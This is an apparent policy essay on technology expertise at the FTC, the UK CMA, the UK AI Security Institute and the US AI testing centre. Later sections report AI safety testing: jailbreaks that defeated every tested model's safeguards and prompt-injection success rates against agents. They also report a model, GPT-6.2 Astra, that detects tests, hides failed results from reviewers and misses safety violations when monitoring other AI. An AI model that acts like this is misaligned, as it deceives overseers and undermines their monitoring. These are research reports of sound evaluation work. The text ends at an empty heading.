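In 2019 the FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, told Congress in a letter that the agency had five full-time technologists. The Washington Post's *The government's top Silicon Valley watchdog only has five full-time technologists* (2019) reported that another 40 employees worked full time on privacy. Simons wrote that the UK's data protection regulator had about 500 staff. The 2015 figure of 15 included lawyers, so comparing it with the 2019 figure of five doesn't show that the agency had lost technologists.

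By late 2021 the FTC had nine technologists, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*, and its chief technologist, Erie Meyer, had just left after a few months. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when Felten arrived, doubted that the agency had ever had ten technologists at once, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators agree FTC needs new resources, staff to police privacy*.

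In February 2023 the commissioners voted unanimously to create an Office of Technology under Stephanie Nguyen. Nextgov's *FTC Launches New Office of Technology for 'In-House Skills'* (2023) says its duties included highlighting emerging technologies that would affect the agency's work. Nguyen told Popular Science (*The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*) that about 12 hires would roughly double the number of technologists. Sixteen months later, Nguyen's *The Great Doing* (2024) described her team as "about a dozen" people, including an engineer who had built a privacy browser for the iPhone, a mathematician who studied online advertising and a journalist who had investigated algorithms.

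The Trump administration kept the office, but the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replaced its leader, Nguyen, with Jake Denton, a former policy researcher at a conservative think tank, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025) reported that the agency dismissed around a dozen employees weeks later, including some from the Office of Technology. By December the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) listed Ian Mason as the office's acting head.

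The Office of Technology still exists, and the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, from April 2026, lists it among the offices that support the main bureaus. But in testimony to the Senate that month, the FTC (2026) did not include it among the four components it named as carrying out the agency's work. The agency as a whole is also shrinking, from the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in fiscal 2024 to a requested 1,183 for 2027. The privacy division had lost only four of its 48 full-time staff by August 2025, according to Hughes (2025), in *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts*.

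### What the staff saw early

Password Protected's *FTC Launches Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015) credits the mobile unit with its best-known reports, which dealt with children's apps. To test an app, an investigator connects a phone to the internet through a computer that records the phone's traffic, uses the app as a child would, and searches the recording for details such as the phone's identification number. In December 2012, staff reported that 59% of the 400 apps they examined sent the phone's identification number, location or phone number to the developer or another company, while only 20% disclosed anything about their privacy practices.

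Nine days later the Commission extended its children's privacy rule to cover location and the identifiers that companies use to track people over time. The Commission had begun reviewing the rule in 2010, so the report did not prompt the change, but it gave commissioners measurements to compare with companies' assurances.

The staff's earliest warning concerned apps that could detect what their users were watching on television. SilverPush, an advertising company, supplied code that let an app pick up inaudible signals in TV programmes through the phone's microphone. In March 2016 FTC staff wrote to 12 developers whose apps contained the code. SilverPush said that no programmes aimed at American households carried the signals, so the warning came before the practice had harmed them.

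The FTC published advice on facial recognition 11 years before it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of the technology. It held a workshop in December 2011 and published a staff report in October 2012, advising companies to get people's consent before identifying them from images. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, objected that nobody had shown any misuse. According to the FTC's later complaint, Rite Aid began using facial recognition to look for shoplifters in October 2012. Reuters exposed the programme in 2020. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged innocent customers, and it banned Rite Aid from using such surveillance for five years.

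The agency was slower to notice deceptive interface design, often called dark patterns. A common example is a website that lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them go through several pages to cancel. The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. In 2019 researchers at Princeton, Felten's university, ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping sites and found such designs on 11% of them. The FTC held a workshop on dark patterns in 2021 and published a staff report in September 2022.

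Large cases soon followed. In December 2022 Epic Games, maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to refund $245 million to customers the FTC said it had tricked into purchases. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims about how it enrolled people in Prime and made it hard for them to leave. The FTC also issued a rule in 2024 requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. A court had struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule for a similar reason in 2011.

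In a January 2025 summary, the FTC said its technologists work with lawyers to "look around the corner", nearly the same phrase the securities regulator's chairman had used two decades earlier. The summary lists dozens of cases but doesn't identify which ones a technologist found. The staff reports also had several authors, so outsiders can more safely credit these warnings to the agency than to its technologists.

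### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In November 2011, during Felten's first year, the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users. One charge was that apps used by a person's friends could read information the person had restricted to friends. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The order, final in August 2012, barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy settings and required an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

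The FTC had already warned that Facebook apps could read data about their users' friends, the weakness that caused the company's biggest scandal. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, got about 270,000 people to install a personality quiz on Facebook. Through them he collected information on up to 87 million people, and he passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

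The outside assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working in the two-year periods that covered these events. In a 2018 paper, the lawyer Megan Gray pointed out that such assessments could rest largely on managers' statements about their own company's controls. Facebook had learned of Kogan's transfer in December 2015, more than a year before the second period ended, but the FTC opened its new investigation only after newspapers reported the story in March 2018.

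A technical check of the original problem would have taken little work. An investigator with two test accounts could have restricted some details on one to friends, installed an app on the other, and looked at what the app received. This would have shown that apps could still take the restricted details, though not what Kogan did with the data afterwards.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had broken the 2012 order by continuing to share friends' data with apps, and that it had removed a warning about this from its privacy settings four months after the order became final. The new order requires assessors to do their own sampling and testing rather than rely mainly on management's statements. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, told Popular Science in 2023 that in-house staff would likewise free the agency from depending on the companies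 it was supposed to scrutinise.

### The larger British team

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which like the FTC enforces both consumer and competition law, announced a data team in November 2017. The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017) quotes the CMA's chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, saying that the agency did much more digital work than five years earlier. By May 2019 the CMA had recruited 15 data scientists in six months (CMA, 2019). The team had 20 people by October, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA unit* (2019), and almost 50 by June 2022, according to Hunt's *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022).

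Stefan Hunt founded and led the unit, so he writes as an insider, but his account is unusually specific about hiring. He found good people more easily than he had expected. He advertised many jobs at once, tested candidates by having them write code, and stressed the importance of regulating large technology companies. Managers who understood both technology and competition law were harder to find.

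In his first plan, Hunt had also assumed that data scientists would be happy to join investigations, but most wanted to keep writing code and disliked work that consisted of reading documents and attending meetings. He therefore created a separate group, called technology insight, for people who understood the technology and cared more about the cases. Often one or two of them were enough to change an investigation's direction or speed it up.

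The British unit's lead was smaller than its headcount of 50 suggests, because that count included specialists who recover files from devices and sort documents. About 25 worked directly on cases, alongside roughly 100 economists. Those 25 were still about twice as many as Nguyen's office had two years later, even though the British agency had fewer staff overall.

The technology insight group also ran the CMA's horizon scanning. By mid-2022 the group had studied cloud computing, privacy technology, connected home devices and the metaverse, a proposed network of virtual worlds that has so far attracted far fewer people than its promoters predicted. Hunt thought scanning was less immediately productive than advising on cases, but argued that early notice let the agency choose milder measures.

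His main example is Google's plan to block third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites, in its Chrome browser. The CMA feared that their replacement would strengthen Google's position in advertising and opened a case in January 2021, before the change took effect. Three members of Hunt's unit joined the investigation. Google accepted binding commitments in 2022 and later abandoned the plan, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. The CMA acted early, but no one can say how much harm it prevented, because Google never made the change.

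The unit has continued since Hunt, its founder, left. The CMA's *Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer* describes a post that now oversees the unit, the agency's artificial intelligence work and its internal technology.

### Ways to get scarce experts

American agencies have used several routes to specialists whom they cannot recruit on ordinary terms:

| Route | Example | Usual stay | Size or cost |
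|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay scale | Securities and Exchange Commission, from 2002 | Open-ended | Covers the whole agency |
| Secondment | National Science Foundation, 2012 | Up to four years | 184 people, each costing about $36,000 a year more than an employee |
| Fellowship | US Tech Force, announced December 2025 | Two years | About 1,000 people planned, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year |
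| Borrowed laboratory | NASA, for the vehicle safety regulator, 2010–11 | Ten months | About $1.5 million |

Pay matters most when staff can easily compare it with a rival's offer. In 2025 the general federal pay scale, which the FTC uses, was capped at $195,200, less than many experienced software engineers earn. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission its own pay scale after turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners reached 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar government jobs, according to the Government Accountability Office. A higher pay limit helps only if managers use it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has barely used the pay powers it received in 2024.

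Secondment avoids the pay limit because the expert remains an employee of a university, which the agency reimburses. The figures for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, come from its inspector general, who thought the extra cost too high. That cost might be worth paying for a rare skill. The bigger drawback for a regulator is that the expert leaves just after learning how the agency works.

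Fellowships bring in younger people and have the same problem. The FTC's first order bound Facebook for 20 years, and a technologist on a two-year term would have covered only a tenth of that. The Tech Force also has corporate partners, including Apple, Google and Nvidia, that agreed to consider its members for jobs afterwards. This may attract good applicants, but it raises the question of how they will treat those companies during their terms.

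### NASA and the Toyota investigation

In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had to decide whether faulty electronics were making Toyotas accelerate on their own. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronic throttle, in which sensors and software had replaced the cable between pedal and engine. Representative Henry Waxman said officials had told his staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers.

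The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration turned to NASA engineers, who check spacecraft software. They examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation and took apart pedals from cars whose owners had complained. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the large, sudden accelerations drivers described, but warned that nobody could realistically prove that the electronics were never to blame. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, nevertheless announced without qualification that there was no electronic cause.

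Lawyers for crash victims later hired Michael Barr, a software specialist, who had well over a year to examine the code. He testified in an Oklahoma trial in 2013 that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the program that controlled the throttle. He also said NASA's engineers had wrongly believed that the memory had built-in protection against such errors. The jury found against Toyota, which disputed his conclusions and settled before the jury could award punitive damages. Barr's evidence does not show that software caused the other reported accidents.

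NASA gave the regulator skills that would have taken it years to build, and at modest cost. But NASA's team relied partly on information from Toyota, and after the team left, the regulator had few people who could judge a new claim such as Barr's. In 2012 a National Academies panel concluded that the regulator had been justified in closing its investigation, but urged it to set up a standing committee of outside experts on vehicle electronics.

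### Staff who later join industry

Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it, or be stricter to show how capable they are. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, using data on 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally pursued their cases harder than colleagues who did not. The exception was the Washington headquarters, where they found some signs of leniency.

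David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) reached a compatible result for bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They followed about 35,000 careers and found that more people left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, perhaps because strict rules make people who understand them more valuable.

By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. The effect was strongest in years when the companies were recruiting, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, measured by citations from later patents.

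The difference may lie in what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies can use someone who has been a tough opponent, whereas a company seeking a patent benefits directly from a generous examiner. A technologist who investigates a platform and then joins it is closer to the examiner's position. None of the three studies covered technologists, so this is an inference.

In 2019 the campaign group Public Citizen found that 26 of 41 senior FTC officials over two decades had worked for technology interests before or after their time at the agency. The count does not show whether they were lenient toward those interests. Felten and most of his early successors came from universities, which reduced the risk of such leniency but also made their stays short.

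### Answers to the four questions

The FTC's staff were right about tracking by apps and about facial recognition, and they caught the listening software before it reached American viewers. Outside researchers were ahead of the agency on deceptive design. The agency failed most clearly with Facebook, where it identified the danger but left the checking to a firm that did not find it. False alarms are hard to count because workshops and reports usually raised concerns without predicting when they would matter.

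Lead times varied from more than a decade for facial recognition to almost nothing for deceptive design. Most of the delay over Rite Aid came from the FTC not knowing what the company was doing, and a better forecast would not have changed that. The CMA's action on Google's cookies is the best example in the US or the UK of a regulator stepping in before a change took effect.

The FTC made the most use of its technologists' work in individual cases, because it could apply an old, general law. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, so Facebook faced a large penalty only after it had broken an order. The rule on cancelling subscriptions was struck down because it lacked an economic analysis, a problem that hiring more technologists would not have solved.

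When the FTC appointed Felten, it hired one person on leave from a university, and 13 years later its technology office still had only about a dozen people. The CMA reached 20 within a year of starting its main recruitment by hiring a group at once and giving them work they wanted to do. Both agencies attracted good applicants without matching the pay of large technology companies, but the FTC repeatedly lost its top technologist.

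## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models for the British government and advises ministers on their risks. It has more than 100 technical staff, several times as many as the Federal Trade Commission's technology office, but it cannot make rules or stop a company from releasing a model. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which makes it a foresight unit by its own account. Since December 2025 it has published enough dated measurements for outsiders to check some of its foresight.

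### From taskforce to institute

The government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in spring 2023, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the think tank IAPS, found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, helped write standards and brought governments and companies together, and most of this work supported model testing.

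In February 2025 ministers renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics quoted by IAPS had complained that the first AI safety institutes were already neglecting bias, so the change moved the institute further from what they wanted.

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can merge or close it without asking Parliament. It therefore lacks the legal protection that Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office.

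### How it tests a model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let the institute test their models, often before release. Its staff use a model over the internet, much as a paying software developer would. The version they test may have different safeguards from the one released to the public.

For its simplest tests, the institute wrote more than 280 questions on biology and a similar number on chemistry. People with doctorates in those fields scored 38% and 48%. Staff also ask models to write complete laboratory instructions, which another AI model marks out of ten, and they have tried some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the marking. In a cyber range, a model starts inside a simulated company network and tries to complete a long attack. Human experts try to bypass a model's safeguards. In some studies, volunteers attempt a task with or without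 AI so that researchers can measure how much it helps.

The institute tracks progress over time with a measure called a time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR. Researchers estimate how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. It would therefore complete about four in five hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled those in the test.

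### What the institute has found

For its first two years the institute shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. In December 2025 it published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its staff had usually run each task ten times per model. These are some of the changes they measured:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
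|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards on biological weapons questions | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

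The last row shows an improvement in safety. But staff eventually found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection was much weaker on subjects other than biology. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them, and more capable models did not reliably have better ones.

In one study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Being able to write feasible instructions doesn't mean being able to carry them out, though the institute also found that novices with access to an AI model could succeed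 at hard laboratory tasks.

In the institute's largest study of people, published in *Science*, more than 76,000 participants discussed political issues with AI models. Larger models changed people's opinions more, but training a model to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In a separate experiment, however, people who researched political questions with AI ended up no more misinformed than people who searched the internet themselves.

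The institute also tracks how far open models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and strip out its safeguards, while the owner of a closed model can monitor users and fix weaknesses. In 2026 it estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives a rough idea of how much notice a government gets. If staff find a dangerous skill in a new closed model, criminals may be able to download a model with the same skill about half a year later.

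### Comparing the trend lines with what followed

The institute's staff warned that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast", but a government that uses a trend line to prepare will treat it as a forecast. Three of the institute's published findings can be compared with later events.

The first is the growth of hacking skills. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and described this as an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. In February 2026 its staff revised the figure to 4.7 months, as the institute disclosed that May in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference is large once it compounds. The table applies each rate to Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes:

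| Estimate made in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Expected horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 32 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 52 minutes |

By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks in the test, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The projection is rough because it starts from a single model rather than the institute's fitted line, but no reasonable starting point would account for a gap that large. The Trends Report had also found that models struggled to get past the early stages of one of the institute's two cyber ranges. Five months later, Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three on the other.

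The institute acknowledged that it had little data. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and staff had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. To compare old models with new ones, staff also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which understated what the newest models could do. Leaving out any single model moved the estimate for the earlier trend only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute said it could not yet tell whether the jump in 2026 was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

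In the same post, the institute's staff wrote that British organisations would have to deal with the resulting risks "in the coming months". This warning was specific enough to check. In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the Prime Minister said the evidence suggested that AI had helped the attackers. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on defence against such attacks, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may be due to victims becoming better at recognising AI's involvement. Even so, the institute's warning looks correct, and it came about six months ahead.

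The third comparison concerns models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. For the Trends Report, the institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming deliberately. It found none, though a few models had detected the test and behaved differently. Staff expected such behaviour to become harder to detect as models improved. By November 2026 they had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which identified its situation as a possible test in 85% of runs and hid failed results from reviewers. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because hiding a failure is different from failing deliberately. But that finding had stayed reassuring for less than a year, and the staff's warning had proved right. Such behaviour also makes the institute's job harder, because a model that detects a possible test may behave better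 in it than in use.

The institute's main mistake was underestimating the pace of progress. Its staff corrected the eight-month estimate within three months, to a figure close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks. They could do so because they test new models as they appear, which also means that a wrong estimate of the pace does not leave ministers misinformed for long about what models can do now. But frequent testing gives less notice than a good forecast would, and the institute first learned that a model could finish its cyber ranges when it saw one do so.

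### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page warning to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* appeared on the government's website the next day.

The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. They wrote that AI companies were already using AI to develop new models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of their figures. Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued the computing its research agents used in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

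De Zoete and Burnikell argued that if AI systems take over more of the work of developing AI, progress could speed up while people become less able to monitor it. They wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems. They gave the example of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had hidden failures and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. This matters because companies increasingly use AI to check other AI systems.

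In the sentence that Burnham read out to MPs, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They gave no date or probability, so the letter can't be scored in the way the hacking estimates can, though its claims about Astra and about AI's share of research are specific enough for others to check. The institute had already published a report in May on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

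Burnham's response was quick. He quoted the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and called the prospect of self-improving AI a dangerous tipping point. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement:

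- people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong;
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks;
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. He wants the G20 countries to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027.

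This is strong evidence that the prime minister listens to the institute, but weaker evidence that the letter changed his mind. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and he asked the institute to publish the letter to coincide with his appearance. The extra money for AI testing and cyber defence was already in the Budget. He ordered a review of government cyber defences because of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports him saying it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since he took office.

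None of the steps he announced requires companies to submit models for testing. The principle of independent checking would matter most to the institute's work, but for now it is a proposal to other governments.

### Depending on the companies it tests

A company can train and release an AI model without showing it to the institute, whereas embryo researchers in Britain need a licence. Critics argue that this makes the institute dependent on the companies it is meant to scrutinise. IAPS thought such institutes' closeness to companies had been productive, but warned that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

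Events in September 2026 showed that the institute also depends on the American government. Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The two companies had launched three models two days before Politico's report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

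The Trump administration dropped the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute has since reported its results on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has not lost access altogether.

A short gap like that can matter. The whole jump in hacking skills in early 2026 came from two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the institute had been unable to test them, its staff would have kept telling ministers that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The institute can usually catch up by testing a model after release, but not if the company releases it only to selected American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

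The institute's access to models can also be too shallow. Staff often cannot retrain a model, which is one of the best ways to find out what a determined attacker could do with it, and the institute acknowledges that it may underestimate models' abilities as a result. When the first institutes were new, *AI Safety Institutes* argued that thorough evaluation might require more access than companies had volunteered to outsiders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

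The public also gets less information than it could, because the Trends Report doesn't name companies in its own test results. Readers learn that some recent systems were easy to break into, but not which ones. Staff said they aimed to show trends rather than compare developers, but leaving out the names spares the companies that performed worst.

The institute replies that companies cooperate because they benefit. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then its director, said that developers kept working with the institute because its tests were rigorous and grounded in real risks. Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. Free expert testing gives companies a reason to return, and because the scheme was voluntary, it could start in 2023 without waiting for an Act of Parliament.

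Some evidence suggests that the institute can be blunt. It reported that it had defeated every system's safeguards, and its directors named GPT-6.2 Astra in a public letter that contained unflattering results. An institute captured by the companies would probably have been gentler. But this evidence covers only the models the companies chose to share, and the institute cannot require them to share the others.

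A legal right to test models would reduce the institute's dependence on the companies, and the European Union's AI Office already has such powers. That right would not have solved the whole problem in September, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and a request from the White House. They might have delayed their British releases instead.

### Money, staff and pay

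Bloomberg, quoted by Stan, calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its budget was about £66 million in 2025–26. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The same package included a separate AI laboratory for biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models the government most needs to test.

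The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, more than half of the pay was a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The institute has still recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and it opened an office in San Francisco to be closer to more such people. It attracts them partly with early access to new models, its own computing resources and a structure designed to work like a start-up. Like the data team at Britain's competition regulator, it hired many specialists at once and gave them technical work.

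Recruits from AI companies know how the companies build and test models, which is hard to learn from outside. They may also have friends or shares in those companies, or go on to work for them. The studies of regulators' staff who later joined industry suggest that the risk of bias is greatest when an official's decision directly benefits a possible employer. A favourable test result could benefit a company, but the institute cannot approve or block a release, so its testers have less to offer it than patent examiners do.

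The institute's leadership has changed often. Beaumont had been director for only a few months in December 2025, and de Zoete held the post by September 2026. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and is now the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her roles had given the institute a direct route to Downing Street, and the directors' letter two months later suggests that it kept one afterwards.

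### Answers to the four questions

The institute saw the growth in AI hacking skills clearly, and its concern about models that behave differently in tests has so far held up. Its biggest error was about speed. Its false alarms are hard to count, partly because most of its warnings are less than two years old and partly because its staff avoid making forecasts. Its results before December 2025 went mostly to officials and companies, so outsiders cannot assess its accuracy in its first two years.

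The institute's best-documented lead time is the six months between its May 2026 warning about hacking and the November attacks. That is long enough for an organisation to fix its known security weaknesses but much too short for Parliament to pass an Act. The nuclear researchers had years to persuade their colleagues about small leaks. The institute's lead time has been shrinking as open models catch up.

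The top of government has been quick to use the institute's findings. A prime minister quoted its conclusion to MPs from a letter dated the day before. Companies have also fixed weaknesses that its staff found. But Britain has not yet turned any of the institute's findings into a legal duty on AI developers.

The institute has shown that a government can recruit AI specialists without matching industry pay, at least while ministers are interested and its budget is growing. It has lasted through a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer and then to Andy Burnham. All three prime ministers wanted it, so nobody yet knows how it would fare under one who did not.

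## The US government's AI testing centre

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards, and has had three names in three years. It cannot make rules or block a model's release. Most of the companies that build the leading models are American, so the centre ought to be better placed than any other government tester to notice a new danger. It published some of its results until June 2026, when Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing.

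### Three names

| Name | Period | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Standards and tests for safe AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Voluntary security guidelines, national security tests and comparisons with foreign models |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | Much the same tests, with more direction from the White House |

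President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let its staff test their major models before and after release. That November it founded an international network of government testers and set up a taskforce on national security risks. The taskforce's members include the National Security Agency and the Defense and Energy departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office.

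Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the office that June, dropping the word "safety". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift from safety towards standards and innovation. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, Lutnick asked for guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems. He also wanted the centre to assess foreign models. The centre continued to test AI systems for hacking skills and the ability to help with weapons.

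The centre's latest name follows Trump's order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The new name puts innovation ahead of standards, but there is little sign that it changed the testers' daily work. The bigger change, in who directed them, had begun months earlier.

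### Early reports on American models

The institute published its first evaluations in late 2024, after testing the models jointly with its British counterpart. American staff gave each model 40 public hacking challenges. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% and OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best model they had tested before. The increase from 35% to 45% is only four challenges, so some of it may have been luck. The institute published no trend line or prediction with these figures, so they are useful as a baseline but not as a warning.

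A technical post from January 2025 came closer to a warning about AI agents that read emails or web pages. Such an agent may obey instructions an attacker has planted there as if they came from its user. Staff tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time, but new attacks that staff and British testers devised worked up to 81% of the time. A company that tested its agent only against published attacks would therefore have badly underestimated the danger. Few businesses relied on such agents at the time, so those that read the post had time to prepare.

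In September 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and many companies were already considering them when the centre published its warning.

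### Measuring DeepSeek V4 Pro

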